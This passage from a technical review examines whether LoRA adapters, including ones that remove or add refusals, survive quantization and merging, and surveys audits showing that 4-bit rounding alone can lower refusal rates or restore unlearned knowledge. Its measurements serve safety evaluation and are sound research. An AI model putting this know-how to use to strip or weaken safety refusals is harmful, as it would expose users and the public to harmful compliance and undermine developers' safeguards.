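On MNLI, sharing the adapter gained eight points in one family of formats and lost between eight and fifteen in the other. Results also varied within one family. Ye and colleagues give 64 as their standard rank, but when they varied the rank, the shared adapter scored 0.62% below QLoRA on MNLI at rank 64 instead of 8.11% above. Such large differences between runs make it hard to say how much sharing reduces accuracy.

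The SST-2 results suggest that a lost correction for rounding error is not the main reason the shared adapter did poorly. Rounding error is much smaller at 6 bits than at 3, so an adapter has less to correct and should transfer more easily, yet the gap grew from 0.9 points at 3 bits to 7.3 at 6. The cause may be that the shared adapter had about as much training time as a single QLoRA adapter, but split among several bases, some of them badly damaged. An adapter trained only on full-precision weights would not have this problem, so the shared adapter's losses are weak evidence about how an ordinary published adapter would perform on a quantized base.

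In the same table, QLoRA's accuracy changed by less than a point on all four tests when the base went from 6 bits to 4. Going from 4 bits to 3 lowered it by 8.3 points on SST-2, 3.4 on MNLI, 2.9 on QNLI and 1.2 on QQP. The same reduction lowered the smaller Llama 2 model's accuracy on GSM8K by 3.0 points but did not lower the larger one's. These adapters were all trained on the rounded weights, so they could have compensated for the rounding, but 3-bit bases still reduced accuracy on most of the tests.

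Ye and colleagues propose a compromise called CoA-LoRA. A small network takes a layer's quantization settings as input and outputs an r × r matrix U, and the layer uses B(I + U)A in place of BA, where I is the identity matrix. One training run covers settings from about 2 to 7 bits. On the four tests with NormalFloat bases, average accuracy was 1.74% to 8.89% higher than QLoRA's. Accuracy was nearly the same for settings not used in training as for those that were, and the largest difference, on SST-2, was under 1%.

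For each setting, CoA-LoRA computes B and A from the difference between the original and the rounded weights, and the network then adjusts them. Each base therefore gets its own adapter, and producing it requires the full-precision weights. An ordinary adapter file stays the same whatever base the user loads, so CoA-LoRA does not show that such a file works at every precision.

### Adapters that repair a 2-bit base

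In *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026), Das, Patwari and colleagues at AMD trained adapters solely to undo the effects of rounding. They started with Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, and rounded the "gate" and "up" matrices of its feed-forward blocks to 2 bits, with a separate scale for every 32 weights. These matrices hold nearly half of the model's parameters. Everything else stayed at 16 bits.

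They then trained rank-32 adapters on the rounded matrices by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output probabilities. The teacher was the full-precision Qwen3-4B, and the training data were 10,000 texts it had generated. The table gives scores in percent on some of the 12 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Full precision | 2-bit, no adapter | 2-bit with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
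| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.3 | 24.5 | 60.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 84.9 | 38.4 | 82.5 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a final word) | 59.3 | 3.4 | 53.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.8 | 48.7 | 54.2 |
| TinyGSM8k (school mathematics) | 56.3 | 1.5 | 27.8 |

Without the adapter, the 2-bit model scored 24.5% on MMLU, which is about what guessing would score because each question has four possible answers. With the adapter, the model regained between 80% and 95% of the lost accuracy on nine of the 12 benchmarks, but only 48% on mathematics. Using 10,000 examples from a standard instruction-tuning dataset instead of the model's own text gave similar results.

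Das and colleagues write that each quantized model needs its own adapter, because the pattern of rounding errors is specific to the configuration. Their benchmark comparison always ran the adapter with the base it was trained on, so it does not measure how much performance drops when an adapter is used with a different base. The claim is plausible for adapters like theirs, which are trained only to correct rounding errors and not to add new behaviour.

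The claim does not extend to an adapter trained on full-precision weights, because it has not learned a correction that could be lost. Such an adapter also cannot repair a damaged base. If someone loaded a ready-made adapter beside this 2-bit model, the base would still score near chance on general knowledge, so it would hardly matter whether the adapter's own change had survived.

Das and colleagues' proposed deployment also depends on an adapter still working after its base changes somewhat. A user would train the adapter with the other layers at 16 bits, then round those layers to 4 bits and run the same adapter. Das and colleagues expect this to work because 4-bit rounding does little damage to most models, and they say the next step is to test the full configuration.

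They also tried OLoRA, which derives an adapter's starting values from a decomposition of the layer's weight matrix. It had worked in their earlier research on other kinds of damage, but on quantized weights it gave worse results and could make training diverge, so they went back to the ordinary start at zero. LoftQ may have helped where OLoRA hurt because it decomposes the rounding residual rather than the rounded weights.

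### From 16-bit to 8-bit bases and back

Keeping adapters separate lets a program serve many users from one copy of a model, whereas merging would require a different copy for each adapter. The separate calculation adds proportionally more delay as the base gets faster. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) measured this delay on one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, using the default settings of vLLM, a widely used serving program. A single rank-64 adapter added a delay of 16% per generated token with a 16-bit base, 26% with an 8-bit base and 43% with a 4-bit base. Their EpiLoRA plugin reduces this delay by doing part of the adapter's work while the base multiplication is still running.

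To check that the plugin did not harm quality, Tran and Yu ran two adapters for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, alongside a base model in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Both adapters came from reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. One was trained entirely at 16 bits, and the other on answers sampled from an 8-bit copy of the model.

The 16-bit adapter is similar to a published adapter. Applied separately to the 8-bit base in vLLM, it solved 61.8% of 675 olympiad problems and 54.4% of 272 problems from the Minerva test set, or 59.7% of the two sets combined. With the plugin, it solved 60.8% of the combined set. In the same project, adapters trained at 16 bits and run on a 16-bit base scored between 57.4% and 64.8% on the combined set, and the model without any adapter scored about 50% at either precision. On this evidence, the adapter kept its gain of roughly ten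 points when the base was quantized to 8 bits.

The comparison is imperfect because it sets one adapter's score beside the range of scores from many others, instead of comparing the same adapter file at both precisions. It would still have revealed a large loss. If rounding the base to 8 bits had cancelled half of the gain, the combined score would have been about 55%, below every 16-bit run.

Tran and Yu also tested the opposite move. They trained groups of adapters with 8-bit copies of the base in various ways, and compared each group's accuracy with that of a group trained without an 8-bit copy or in a different arrangement. They scored every adapter first on the engine it had trained with, then on a single 16-bit engine. Across 12 such comparisons, the difference between the groups changed by at most 1.5 points. In the three comparisons with nine runs per group, it changed by 0.1 or less.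 If adapters trained on 8-bit weights contained an important correction for that base, their relative accuracy should have fallen on the 16-bit one, but it did not. The four largest changes all favoured these adapters, but those four comparisons share one group of reference runs, so chance variation in that group could have produced all of them. The two scorings also differed in more than precision, because the first used one answer per problem and the second averaged eight.

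FP8 is a mild test because it rounds much less coarsely than 4-bit formats. Tran and Yu also ran the plugin on a 4-bit NVFP4 base. They measured speed with random adapters, which is enough for timing but doesn't show whether a trained adapter still works.

An adapter kept separate from a quantized base normally stays at 16 bits, but EpiLoRA also lets operators store adapters in 8-bit or 4-bit form to fit more of them in memory. Rounding the adapters proved less safe than rounding the base, with 6 of 24 accuracy checks failing.

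### What an accuracy score can miss

Two setups can have similar accuracy but solve different problems. When Tran and Yu ran the 16-bit adapter beside the same 8-bit base in vLLM and in their plugin, accuracy on the 675 olympiad problems differed by 1.6 points. But vLLM solved 36 problems that the plugin did not, and the plugin solved 47 that vLLM did not, so 83 problems (12%) switched between right and wrong. For the other adapter, 81 problems switched, while accuracy differed by 0.1 points.

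Neither the weights nor the adapter had changed, and both programs always picked the most probable next token. The switches came from tiny differences in the order and precision of the arithmetic, which can change one token and, through it, the rest of a long answer. Even changing the settings within vLLM produces such differences. Each alternative configuration gave a different output from the default on 5 to 9 of 16 test prompts.

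A request-by-request comparison of refusals by a 16-bit and a 4-bit model therefore needs a baseline. Some requests may switch between refusal and compliance because the software performs the arithmetic differently, and only switches beyond that number are evidence about the effect of rounding. The baseline might be lower than for olympiad solutions, because refusals are usually much shorter, but it is unlikely to be zero.

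A model's probabilities can also shift without a change in its accuracy. Tran and Yu used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, to compare the next-token probabilities of an 8-bit engine with those of the 16-bit model in training. For five adapters on the 9-billion-parameter model, the distance was 12 to 21 times as large as between two 16-bit programs. Accuracy after training was about the same, provided that the training corrected for the mismatch. Without the correction, even a smaller mismatch left the trained model 4.9 points less accurate. In that case, both sides used the same 8-bit weights, and the mismatch came from rounding the signals between layers. A mismatch too small to matter in a single test can therefore build up when a model trains on its own output.

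Effect size limits what these tests can detect. Reinforcement learning improved the 9-billion-parameter model by about ten points, and Tran and Yu counted two training methods as equivalent if the uncertainty range of their difference stayed within five points either way. An adapter could lose almost half its effect and still pass. Their most careful comparisons kept that range within 2.6 points, which is still about a quarter of the gain. An adapter that reduced a model's refusal rate from 95% to 5% would have a 90-point effect, so an experiment of the same size could detect a much smaller fractional loss.

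The same rounding harms some abilities much more than others. In the 2-bit model of Das and colleagues, truthfulness fell by 6 points and school mathematics by 55. The repair adapter then restored about 91% of the loss in truthfulness and 48% of the loss in mathematics. Scores for knowledge, reading or mathematics can't predict where refusal falls between these extremes.

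## Experiments with adapters merged into the weights and then rounded

Merging an adapter into a 4-bit model and rounding the weights again can erase most of the adapter's effect or almost none of it, depending mainly on how the software picks the new quantization scales.

### Merging into a 4-bit base

The broadest measurements come from *Scale-QLoRA* by Li, Wang and colleagues, also the source of the scale-doubling result described earlier. They tested four models in 4-bit block formats, where each weight is a 4-bit code multiplied by a scale shared by a block of 16 weights (NVFP4) or 32 weights (MXFP4). Two were Nvidia's NVFP4 conversions of Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. The other two were gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which their developers released with MXFP4 weights.

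Li, Wang and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on top of the 4-bit weights for four tasks: sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77), news into four topics (AGNews) and requests to an assistant into 150 categories (CLINC150), and writing database queries (Spider). They then merged each adapter into the quantized base by expanding the weights to 16 bits, adding the adapter and rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value.

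Each cell in the table has three accuracies, in percent: the 4-bit model alone, the same model with the adapter loaded separately, and the model with the adapter merged and rounded.

| Model | Banking77 | AGNews | CLINC150 | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 / 93.0 / 55.6 | 76.3 / 93.7 / 80.4 | 60.1 / 97.7 / 68.4 | 62.4 / 70.4 / 60.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.6 / 92.8 / 69.5 | 80.8 / 93.9 / 82.8 | 81.0 / 97.5 / 83.5 | 71.3 / 73.9 / 70.6 |
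| gpt-oss-120B | 73.9 / 91.7 / 90.9 | 74.0 / 92.5 / 89.9 | 67.5 / 96.9 / 94.3 | 71.3 / 72.4 / 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.6 / 96.0 / 94.0 | 33.6 / 90.4 / 86.8 | 66.0 / 99.0 / 98.2 | 40.4 / 71.6 / 72.2 |

On Banking77, merging removed about 85% of the Llama model's gain from the adapter. The Qwen model scored a tenth of a point lower than it had without any adapter. The gpt-oss and DeepSeek models never lost more than 3.6 points, even where the adapter had added 30 or more.

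The same adapters gave different results under other rounding methods. Li, Wang and colleagues tried AWQ, GPTQ and a search for the block scale that gives the smallest weight error. The next table shows the percentage of each adapter's accuracy gain that remained after rounding. It omits three Spider results where the gain was 8 points or less, too small for a stable percentage.

| Rounding method | Llama and Qwen (NVFP4) | gpt-oss and DeepSeek (MXFP4) |
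|---|---|---|
| Nearest allowed value | −1% to 24% | 86% to 102% |
| Search for the smallest error | 0% to 24% | −10% to 9% |
| AWQ | 2% to 24% | 81% to 101% |
| GPTQ | 91% to 98% | 96% to 102% |

A negative share means the merged model did worse than the model without an adapter. The largest loss, 59.8 points, came from the error-minimizing search on DeepSeek, where AGNews accuracy fell from 90.4% to 30.6%.

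One experiment merged the adapter into only some blocks of gpt-oss, to test whether the adapter survives only where a block's scale moves. The full merge scored 89.4%, against 92.6% for the separately loaded adapter and 74.6% for the model alone. Merging only the 30% of blocks whose scale had doubled gave 89.6%, while merging only the other 70% gave 74.7%, almost the same as the model alone.

A further test pointed to the choice of scales as the cause. Li, Wang and colleagues kept the scales from the error-minimizing search, which had reduced gpt-oss to 75.6% on AGNews, and let GPTQ choose the codes. Accuracy rose to 92.1%, as we would expect, since GPTQ carries changes lost in rounding over to later columns. However, GPTQ needs sample inputs, and gpt-oss and DeepSeek are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. A modest sample may leave some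 sub-networks with too little data.

The difference between the NVFP4 and MXFP4 results can't be attributed to format alone, because the models also differ in size, design and scoring method. The comparison between rounding methods is better controlled because it uses the same adapter on gpt-oss. The adapter's effect remained after nearest-value rounding but disappeared after rounding with the error-minimizing search.

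On a sample of the Llama model's matrices, the weights moved by only about 1% of the adapter's size, yet merging preserved 13% to 24% of the accuracy gain. Li, Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but it is a reason not to infer lost behaviour directly from lost weight changes.

These adapters were trained on the 4-bit weights, whereas typical published adapters are trained in full precision. The effect of rounding depends on the size of an adapter's changes relative to the rounding step, not on how the adapter was trained. The larger an adapter's changes, the less it should therefore lose to rounding.

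### Survival in the weights and in the output

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Half of the Memory Wall*, measured the loss in EDGE0, their program that runs a 35-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer by reading most of the 4-bit weights from disk as needed. An adapter compensates for errors caused by rounding and by a shortcut that guesses which weights to read next. The researchers tried merging this adapter into the 4-bit weights and rounding again.

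For the weights, they defined survival as

Σ(m · δ) / Σδ²

where δ is the change the adapter intended for a weight and m is the change that remained after rounding. The result is 100% if every intended change survives exactly and 0% if none does. One attention matrix kept 34% and one dense matrix (an ordinary fully connected layer) kept 2%. They attribute the loss to the size of the changes, typically about 0.001, which is below the 4-bit step.

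This measure counts only movement in the intended direction, so random movement in other directions does not affect it. The theory predicts that merging the adapter into original weights lying off the 4-bit grid would give a value near 100%, with a good deal of noise. We would expect low figures like these if the base had already been rounded. The figures for the two matrices may differ because the changes to the attention matrix were larger relative to its quantization step, but Lin and colleagues do not test this.

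They also compared the scores that the model assigned to every possible first token of its reply:

1 − ‖unmerged − merged‖ / ‖unmerged − no adapter‖

This gave 18%, meaning the merged model's scores were still 82% as far from those of the separately loaded adapter as the scores of the model with no adapter. The figure comes from only the first token of the reply to one fixed prompt. Noise also lowers it, because any random change in the scores increases the distance in the numerator. The result supports the decision to keep the adapter separate, but it is a poor estimate of how much of the adapter's behaviour survives across many prompts.

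### Merging at 16 bits

Merging an adapter can weaken it even when the weights stay at 16 bits. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained adapters that make a model ignore misleading hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They used Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared several training methods.

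The tolerance for merging was set before the results were examined. A merged model had to give the same answer as the unmerged one on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts, and none of three main rates could differ by more than 2 points. Only 3 of 51 trained models passed.

Most of the failures don't indicate that the adapter lost its effect. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, and small differences in arithmetic can flip some answers, as they did in Tran and Yu's runs. For every method but one, the main rates moved by at most 1.6 points on average, sometimes in the adapter's favour.

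The exception was rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to choose the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it. On Gemma, the merged model followed misleading hints more often than the unmerged one, by 3.3 points for the kind of hint used in training and 5.9 points for other kinds. Unmerged RMCT had reduced these rates by about 40 and 26 points, so merging undid roughly a twelfth of the reduction for the trained kind and a fifth for the others. On Llama, the increases were 1.3 and 2.5 points.

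Gupta and colleagues suggest that the update was small and spread out, and that 16-bit rounding partly erased it, but they did not compare the weights directly. A low learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because another method trained on Gemma at the same rate lost almost nothing when merged. RMCT also adapted more of the model's matrices, which fits the idea that its update was spread out.

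These adapters resemble refusal-changing adapters more than an adapter for sorting bank messages does, because they change how a model responds to pressure in a prompt rather than teach it a new task. Most of their effect survived rounding to 16 bits, but rounding to 4 bits would be far coarser.

### QA-LoRA: storing the change in the offsets

Xu and colleagues avoid the second rounding by restricting what the adapter can learn. Their method, QA-LoRA, requires a format that stores each weight as

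weight = α × code + β

where the scale α and the offset β are shared by a group of weights and the code is a whole number from 0 to 15 at 4 bits. Suppose α is 0.05, β is −0.35 and the adapter adds 0.001 to every weight in the group. Changing β to −0.349 has exactly that effect, and every code stays the same. If the adapter adds 0.001 to one weight and subtracts 0.002 from another, no single offset can express both changes.

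In principle, the changes within a group could also differ by whole multiples of α, because the codes could change to account for those differences. Gradient training can't easily search for whole multiples, so Xu and colleagues require one constant change per group.

They first considered a single group for each column of the matrix. This makes all the rows of their A matrix identical and reduces the adapter to rank 1, which they say significantly lowers accuracy. QA-LoRA therefore works in four steps:

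1. Split each column into smaller groups, each with its own scale and offset.
2. Sum the layer's inputs within each group before they reach A, so that every weight in a group receives the same change.
3. Train B and the smaller A on top of the 4-bit weights.
4. After training, add each group's change to its offset.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, a rank-16 adapter and groups of 32 weights, A shrinks from 65,536 numbers to 2,048, while B stays at 65,536. This makes the adapter less flexible, but the additional scales and offsets make the quantized model more flexible.

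Xu and colleagues tested Meta's LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They report that on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, QA-LoRA consistently beat QLoRA adapters that were merged and then rounded, with a larger advantage at lower bit widths. QA-LoRA did about as well as QLoRA adapters left unrounded, and its merged model runs as fast as any other quantized model because it has no separate adapter to compute.

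QA-LoRA depends on the file format because it stores the adapter's change in the quantization offsets. NVFP4 and MXFP4 have no offsets, so they can't store the change. GGUF's Q4_K type does have them, but llama.cpp rounds them to 6 bits, so storing the change there would add another rounding. Someone with a ready-made adapter would have to retrain it to use QA-LoRA.

### Training through the rounding

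Quantization-aware training accepts that rounding will happen and lets training see the result. Each training step works as follows:

1. Add the current adapter to the stored weights.
2. Round the sum exactly as the final file will.
3. Run the model on the rounded weights and compute the loss.
4. Adjust B and A as though the rounding in step 2 had not happened.

Step 4, called the straight-through estimator, is necessary because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training.

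L4Q (Jeon, Kim and Kim, 2024) combines LoRA with quantization-aware training in this way. Li, Wang and colleagues tested their own version, QAT-LoRA, built for the NVFP4 and MXFP4 formats, so their results are only indirect evidence about L4Q. Merging a QAT-LoRA adapter changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on every model and task. On Banking77, the merged Llama model scored 93.0%, compared with 55.6% after ordinary merging.

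Training is slower because every step rounds every adapted weight. On the Llama model, a step took 1,401 milliseconds, compared with 308 for ordinary adapter training. On the Qwen model, it took 8,882 milliseconds instead of 4,054.

A QAT-LoRA adapter also depends on the rounding rule it trained with. Li, Wang and colleagues quantized the merged Llama weights to NVFP4 in six ways, using five independent programs or scripts, and no two outputs matched exactly. Differences between rules of the same general kind lowered accuracy by about a point. For example, the rounding that Hugging Face's library applies when loading a model gave 91.6% on Banking77 instead of 92.6%. Rounding toward zero, which they never observed in deployed software, reduced the merged Llama model's accuracy to 0%, although it lowered the accuracy of the model without an adapter by at most 5.7 points.

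The unrounded sum of weights and adapter also scored 0%. Only the rounded weights affected the loss during training, so the unrounded sum could probably change freely as long as it rounded to the right values. This makes QAT-LoRA a poor choice for an adapter that other people will load separately or merge with their own tools.

Sandha and colleagues applied the same principle to their 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, keeping Nvidia's stored scales fixed. They compared it with an ordinary adapter trained on the same data in the same order. After merging at 16 bits, the surviving changes were nearly identical in size and in alignment with the intended change, but the scores differed:

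| Model, at 16 bits | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter, Nvidia's figure | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| No adapter, measured by Sandha and colleagues | 63.3 | not run |
| Ordinary adapter, merged | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| Adapter trained through the rounding, merged | 69.1 | 72.3 |

Both benchmarks test practical programming with command-line tasks and bug fixes. Sandha and colleagues conclude that how much of an update survives rounding matters less than whether training accounted for the surviving part.

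The evidence for this is suggestive. The 5.6-point gap on Terminal-Bench amounts to about five of its 89 tasks, averaged over four runs. The ordinary adapter was also trained without simulating the serving software's 8-bit attention arithmetic, so rounding of the weights was not the only difference. The comparison also omits the ordinary adapter's score before merging, which would show how much it had gained.

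Training through the rounding can also stall. When Sandha and colleagues used one learning rate for all formats in Nvidia's mixed 8-bit and 4-bit release, none of the 4-bit codes had changed by step 105, when they stopped the run. Until a weight changes enough to cross a rounding boundary, the served model stays the same and the loss shows no progress. They estimated that the 4-bit codes would start to change only if the update were about a hundred times larger. They left the 4-bit weights unchanged and adapted 8-bit and 16-bit parts of the model instead, with a learning rate four times higher for the 8-bit parts.

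### Scale-QLoRA: changing only the scales

NVFP4 and MXFP4 have no offsets, but they have a scale for every block. Li, Wang and colleagues propose Scale-QLoRA, which leaves the 4-bit codes unchanged and trains only those scales. If training raises a block's scale by 10%, all the weights in the block grow by 10%, and their signs and proportions stay the same.

The method uses the product BA as a table of changes to the scales, with one entry per block. For a layer with 4,096 inputs in NVFP4, A therefore needs 256 columns instead of 4,096. Scales also have limited precision. NVFP4 stores each as an 8-bit number multiplied by a factor for the whole matrix, and MXFP4 allows only powers of two. In every training step, the method adds BA to the scales, rounds them to values the format can store, and runs the model with the rounded scales. It uses the straight-through estimator to adjust B and A.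 Merging then writes the same rounded scales that training used.

The merged weights match the trained ones exactly. On Llama, the average accuracy over the four tasks was 88.7%, against 89.0% for QAT-LoRA, a difference within the noise. Rounding the scales during training is essential. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained them at high precision and rounded them only at the end, Banking77 accuracy fell from 93.2% to 65.6%.

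Scale-QLoRA trains faster than QAT-LoRA, at 357 milliseconds per step on Llama, because there are far fewer scales to round than weights. But it is less stable. A learning rate that worked well on Banking77 reduced CLINC150 accuracy to 18.6%, and preventing such failures required early stopping and limits on the scales. One DeepSeek run on Spider scored 70.2%, but a repeat scored 51.8%.

An ordinary adapter is hard to convert into a Scale-QLoRA adapter. Li, Wang and colleagues took an ordinary weight update and kept only the part that block scales could express. That part held one-sixteenth of the update's squared norm, the share expected by chance, and recovered less than half of the accuracy gain. In a separate test on Spider, they fitted scale changes to a QAT-LoRA adapter. The fitted version scored 69.7% with high-precision scales, but rounding the scales lowered this to 61.9%, slightly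 below the 62.4% the model scored without an adapter.

### The cost of keeping the adapter separate

Loading the adapter separately avoids these problems but requires extra computation. On the NVFP4 Llama model, Li, Wang and colleagues measured 144.9 milliseconds per generated token with a separate adapter, 24% more than the 116.8 without one. Reading the prompt took 5.6% longer. These figures come from one run at one batch setting. Tran and Yu's 43% figure for a 4-bit base came from a rank-64 adapter on newer hardware.

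Lin and colleagues found no measurable slowdown in EDGE0, where the adapter takes up 42 MB. Their program generates about 20 tokens per second and spends much of its time assembling weights read from disk, so the adapter's small extra multiplication probably adds little time by comparison. Someone running a model at home may hardly notice the delay, but it matters more to a company that serves many users on fast chips.

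Another option is to expand the 4-bit base to 16 bits, merge the adapter into it, and leave the result at 16 bits. The Llama model then takes 14.96 GiB, compared with 5.61 GiB for the merged 4-bit file and 5.77 GiB for the 4-bit base with a separate adapter. This gives up the memory savings that were the reason for quantizing.

### Models released in 4 bits

Nvidia's 4-bit Llama has a public 16-bit original, so anyone can merge an adapter into the 16-bit weights and round once. The public 16-bit copies of gpt-oss-120B are only expansions of the MXFP4 release, so people outside OpenAI can't merge an adapter before the model is quantized.

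Loading the adapter separately is simpler for a model released with 4-bit weights, such as gpt-oss. The adapter is trained on those weights, even if it uses 16-bit numbers itself. As long as the user keeps the original format, there is no quantization error between the base the adapter was trained on and the base it runs on.

Merging into these models is risky in principle, but it worked with nearest-value rounding, as the first table showed. Li, Wang and colleagues found that Hugging Face's rule for choosing gpt-oss scales matches their nearest-value method bit for bit. That rule would probably keep most of an adapter's effect, while a more careful, error-minimizing quantizer could lose nearly all of it. Either merged file would load and run normally. Sandha and colleagues likewise report that nothing signals an error in their own merges, and that the loss appears only in the weights, the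 benchmarks or the model's behaviour.

### Unlearning as a parallel case

Rounding had already been shown to undo another change in behaviour, unlearning. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues found that, with unlearning methods that also tried to preserve general ability, models at full precision retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After 4-bit rounding, they retained 83%.

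This corresponds to merging before quantization, so that method can also fail when the changes are tiny and diffuse. In 2026, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues tested their LoRA-based unlearning, which makes larger, more concentrated changes. They report that the forgetting persisted in the 4-bit models, which also retained more general usefulness than models unlearned by full fine-tuning. These results agree with the theory.

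The first limit on the parallel with refusal is the size of the changes. The typical change in the EDGE0 adapter, 0.001, was over thirty times larger than the average change that Mishra and Mehreen measured after unlearning. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Someone removing refusals may accept more damage and train a stronger adapter.

Failure also has opposite effects on safety. If rounding erases unlearning, the model regains knowledge that its developer wanted to remove, whereas erasing a refusal-removing adapter makes the model decline harmful requests again. An adapter that adds refusals is a closer match to unlearning, because losing either one makes the model less safe.

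Finally, unlearning and changes to refusal may weaken differently. Unlearning tests look for many separate facts, so each fact that returns raises the score a little. Refusal is closer to a single decision near the start of a response. An adapter could lose much of its strength and still change that decision, then stop working on most requests after losing slightly more. Accuracy on Banking77 and recall of forgotten text can't be used to find that threshold.

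## How quantization alone changes refusal

Quantization alone can change how often a model refuses. The change ranges from nothing measurable to more than 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the particular quantized copy. A test of an adapter therefore needs to measure refusal with and without the adapter, at both 16 bits and 4 bits. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests at 16 bits and 70% at 4 bits, and the adapter lowers both rates to 10%. The adapter lowers refusal by 80 points at 16 bits but only 60 at 4 bits, because quantization had already lowered it by 20.

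### What the audits found

In early tests that randomly altered harmful prompts, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reported that 8-bit models kept their safety while 4-bit models tended to lose some, with a drop of 10.5% for Llama 3. Later audits found a much less regular pattern.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, quantized a Llama and a Mistral model and asked each version 1,067 questions that a model might well decline to answer. A judge model labelled the replies, and its labels matched those of human experts 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of safe replies. QUIK leaves a few unusually large sets of weights unrounded, and QUIP# and AQLM round weights in groups instead of one at a time.

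| Method | Bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP# | 4 | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP# | 2 | 84.3 | 70.1 |

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports an audit that eventually covered 66 quantized variants, in which no method was consistently the safest. For example, QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Five linguists also read replies from several versions of the Llama model and marked 7.4% of the original's replies as unsafe, 7.8% of the 4-bit QUIK model's and 13.5% of the 2-bit QUIP# model's. The QUIP# model also gave garbled or repetitive replies 6.3% of the time, up from 0.7%, so part of its fall in safe replies came from general damage.

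*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest changes in refusal rate. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and calculated refusal rates from a judge model's labels. Among GGUF builds, the rate changed by at most 2.7 percentage points in Q4_K_M and finer types, 8.2 in Q3_K_S, and 16.4 in Q2_K. The largest change was 51.4 points with GPTQ and 56.8 with AWQ.

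A check of general quality would miss many of these losses. Nine builds lost at least 12 points on a separate, more direct refusal score, while the similarity of their ordinary answers to reference texts fell by less than 2 points or rose. The largest loss was 68 points, in the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose similarity score rose by 8.5 points.

Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the builds with hidden losses changed category. But the GGUF builds ran in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ builds, so rounding alone may not explain the difference between formats. The measures of refusal also differed widely in some cases, with phrase matching and the judge giving rates 65 percentage points apart for Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M.

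*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that AWQ made two models comply with more harmful requests at both 4 and 8 bits. The tests used six token-sampling settings, because looser sampling can itself weaken refusals. Across these settings, 4-bit AWQ raised harmful compliance by 4.5 to 17.3 points in Llama-2-7B-Chat and by 5.7 to 7.5 points in Gemma-7B-Instruct. At 8 bits, the increases were 3.4 to 15.9 points for Llama and 5.6 to 7.3 points for Gemma.

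The text of the paper reports a larger effect for Llama, from 29.8% to 42.4%, but those figures come from different sampling settings. The rate rose from 29.8% to 37.1% under one setting and from 25.1% to 42.4% under the other. Chen and colleagues also report harmful compliance as high as 85% for other methods, but those methods fine-tune the model while quantizing it, in some cases on harmful examples, so their results do not isolate the effect of rounding.

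Chen and colleagues then kept the weights they identified as most important for safety at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. Harmful compliance returned to within 1.3 points of the original on both models. Their default setting counts 60% of the weights as important. If they used it here, most of the model was never rounded, and the result is not good evidence that rounding a small set of weights causes the increase in harmful compliance.

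Quantization barely changed other models. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) sent 313 forbidden requests to Gemma 2 9B, three sizes of Qwen3 and a safety-tuned Qwen3. Rounding to NF4 changed the share of harmful replies by at most 1.6 percentage points, and rounding to 8 bits by at most 2.9.

### How measurement error can look like rounding damage

Some of the disagreement comes from the tools that count refusals. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, separate the harmless kind of counting error from the misleading kind. Let π be a model's true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that a detector recognizes, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate is

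m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

and the measured change from 16-bit (f) to quantized (q) is

m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f)π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q)

If the detector has the same error rates at both precisions, the last two terms are zero. A detector better than chance can then understate the true change but not reverse its direction. For example, a detector that catches 60% of refusals and has no false positives would measure a fall from 80% to 70% as a fall from 48% to 42%.

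If rounding changes how a model words its refusals, the measured refusal rate can fall even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose the true rate stays at 80%, but the quantized model phrases its refusals more oddly, so the detector recognizes 80% of them instead of 90%. The measured rate falls from 72% to 64%, and a study would wrongly report an 8-point loss of safety.

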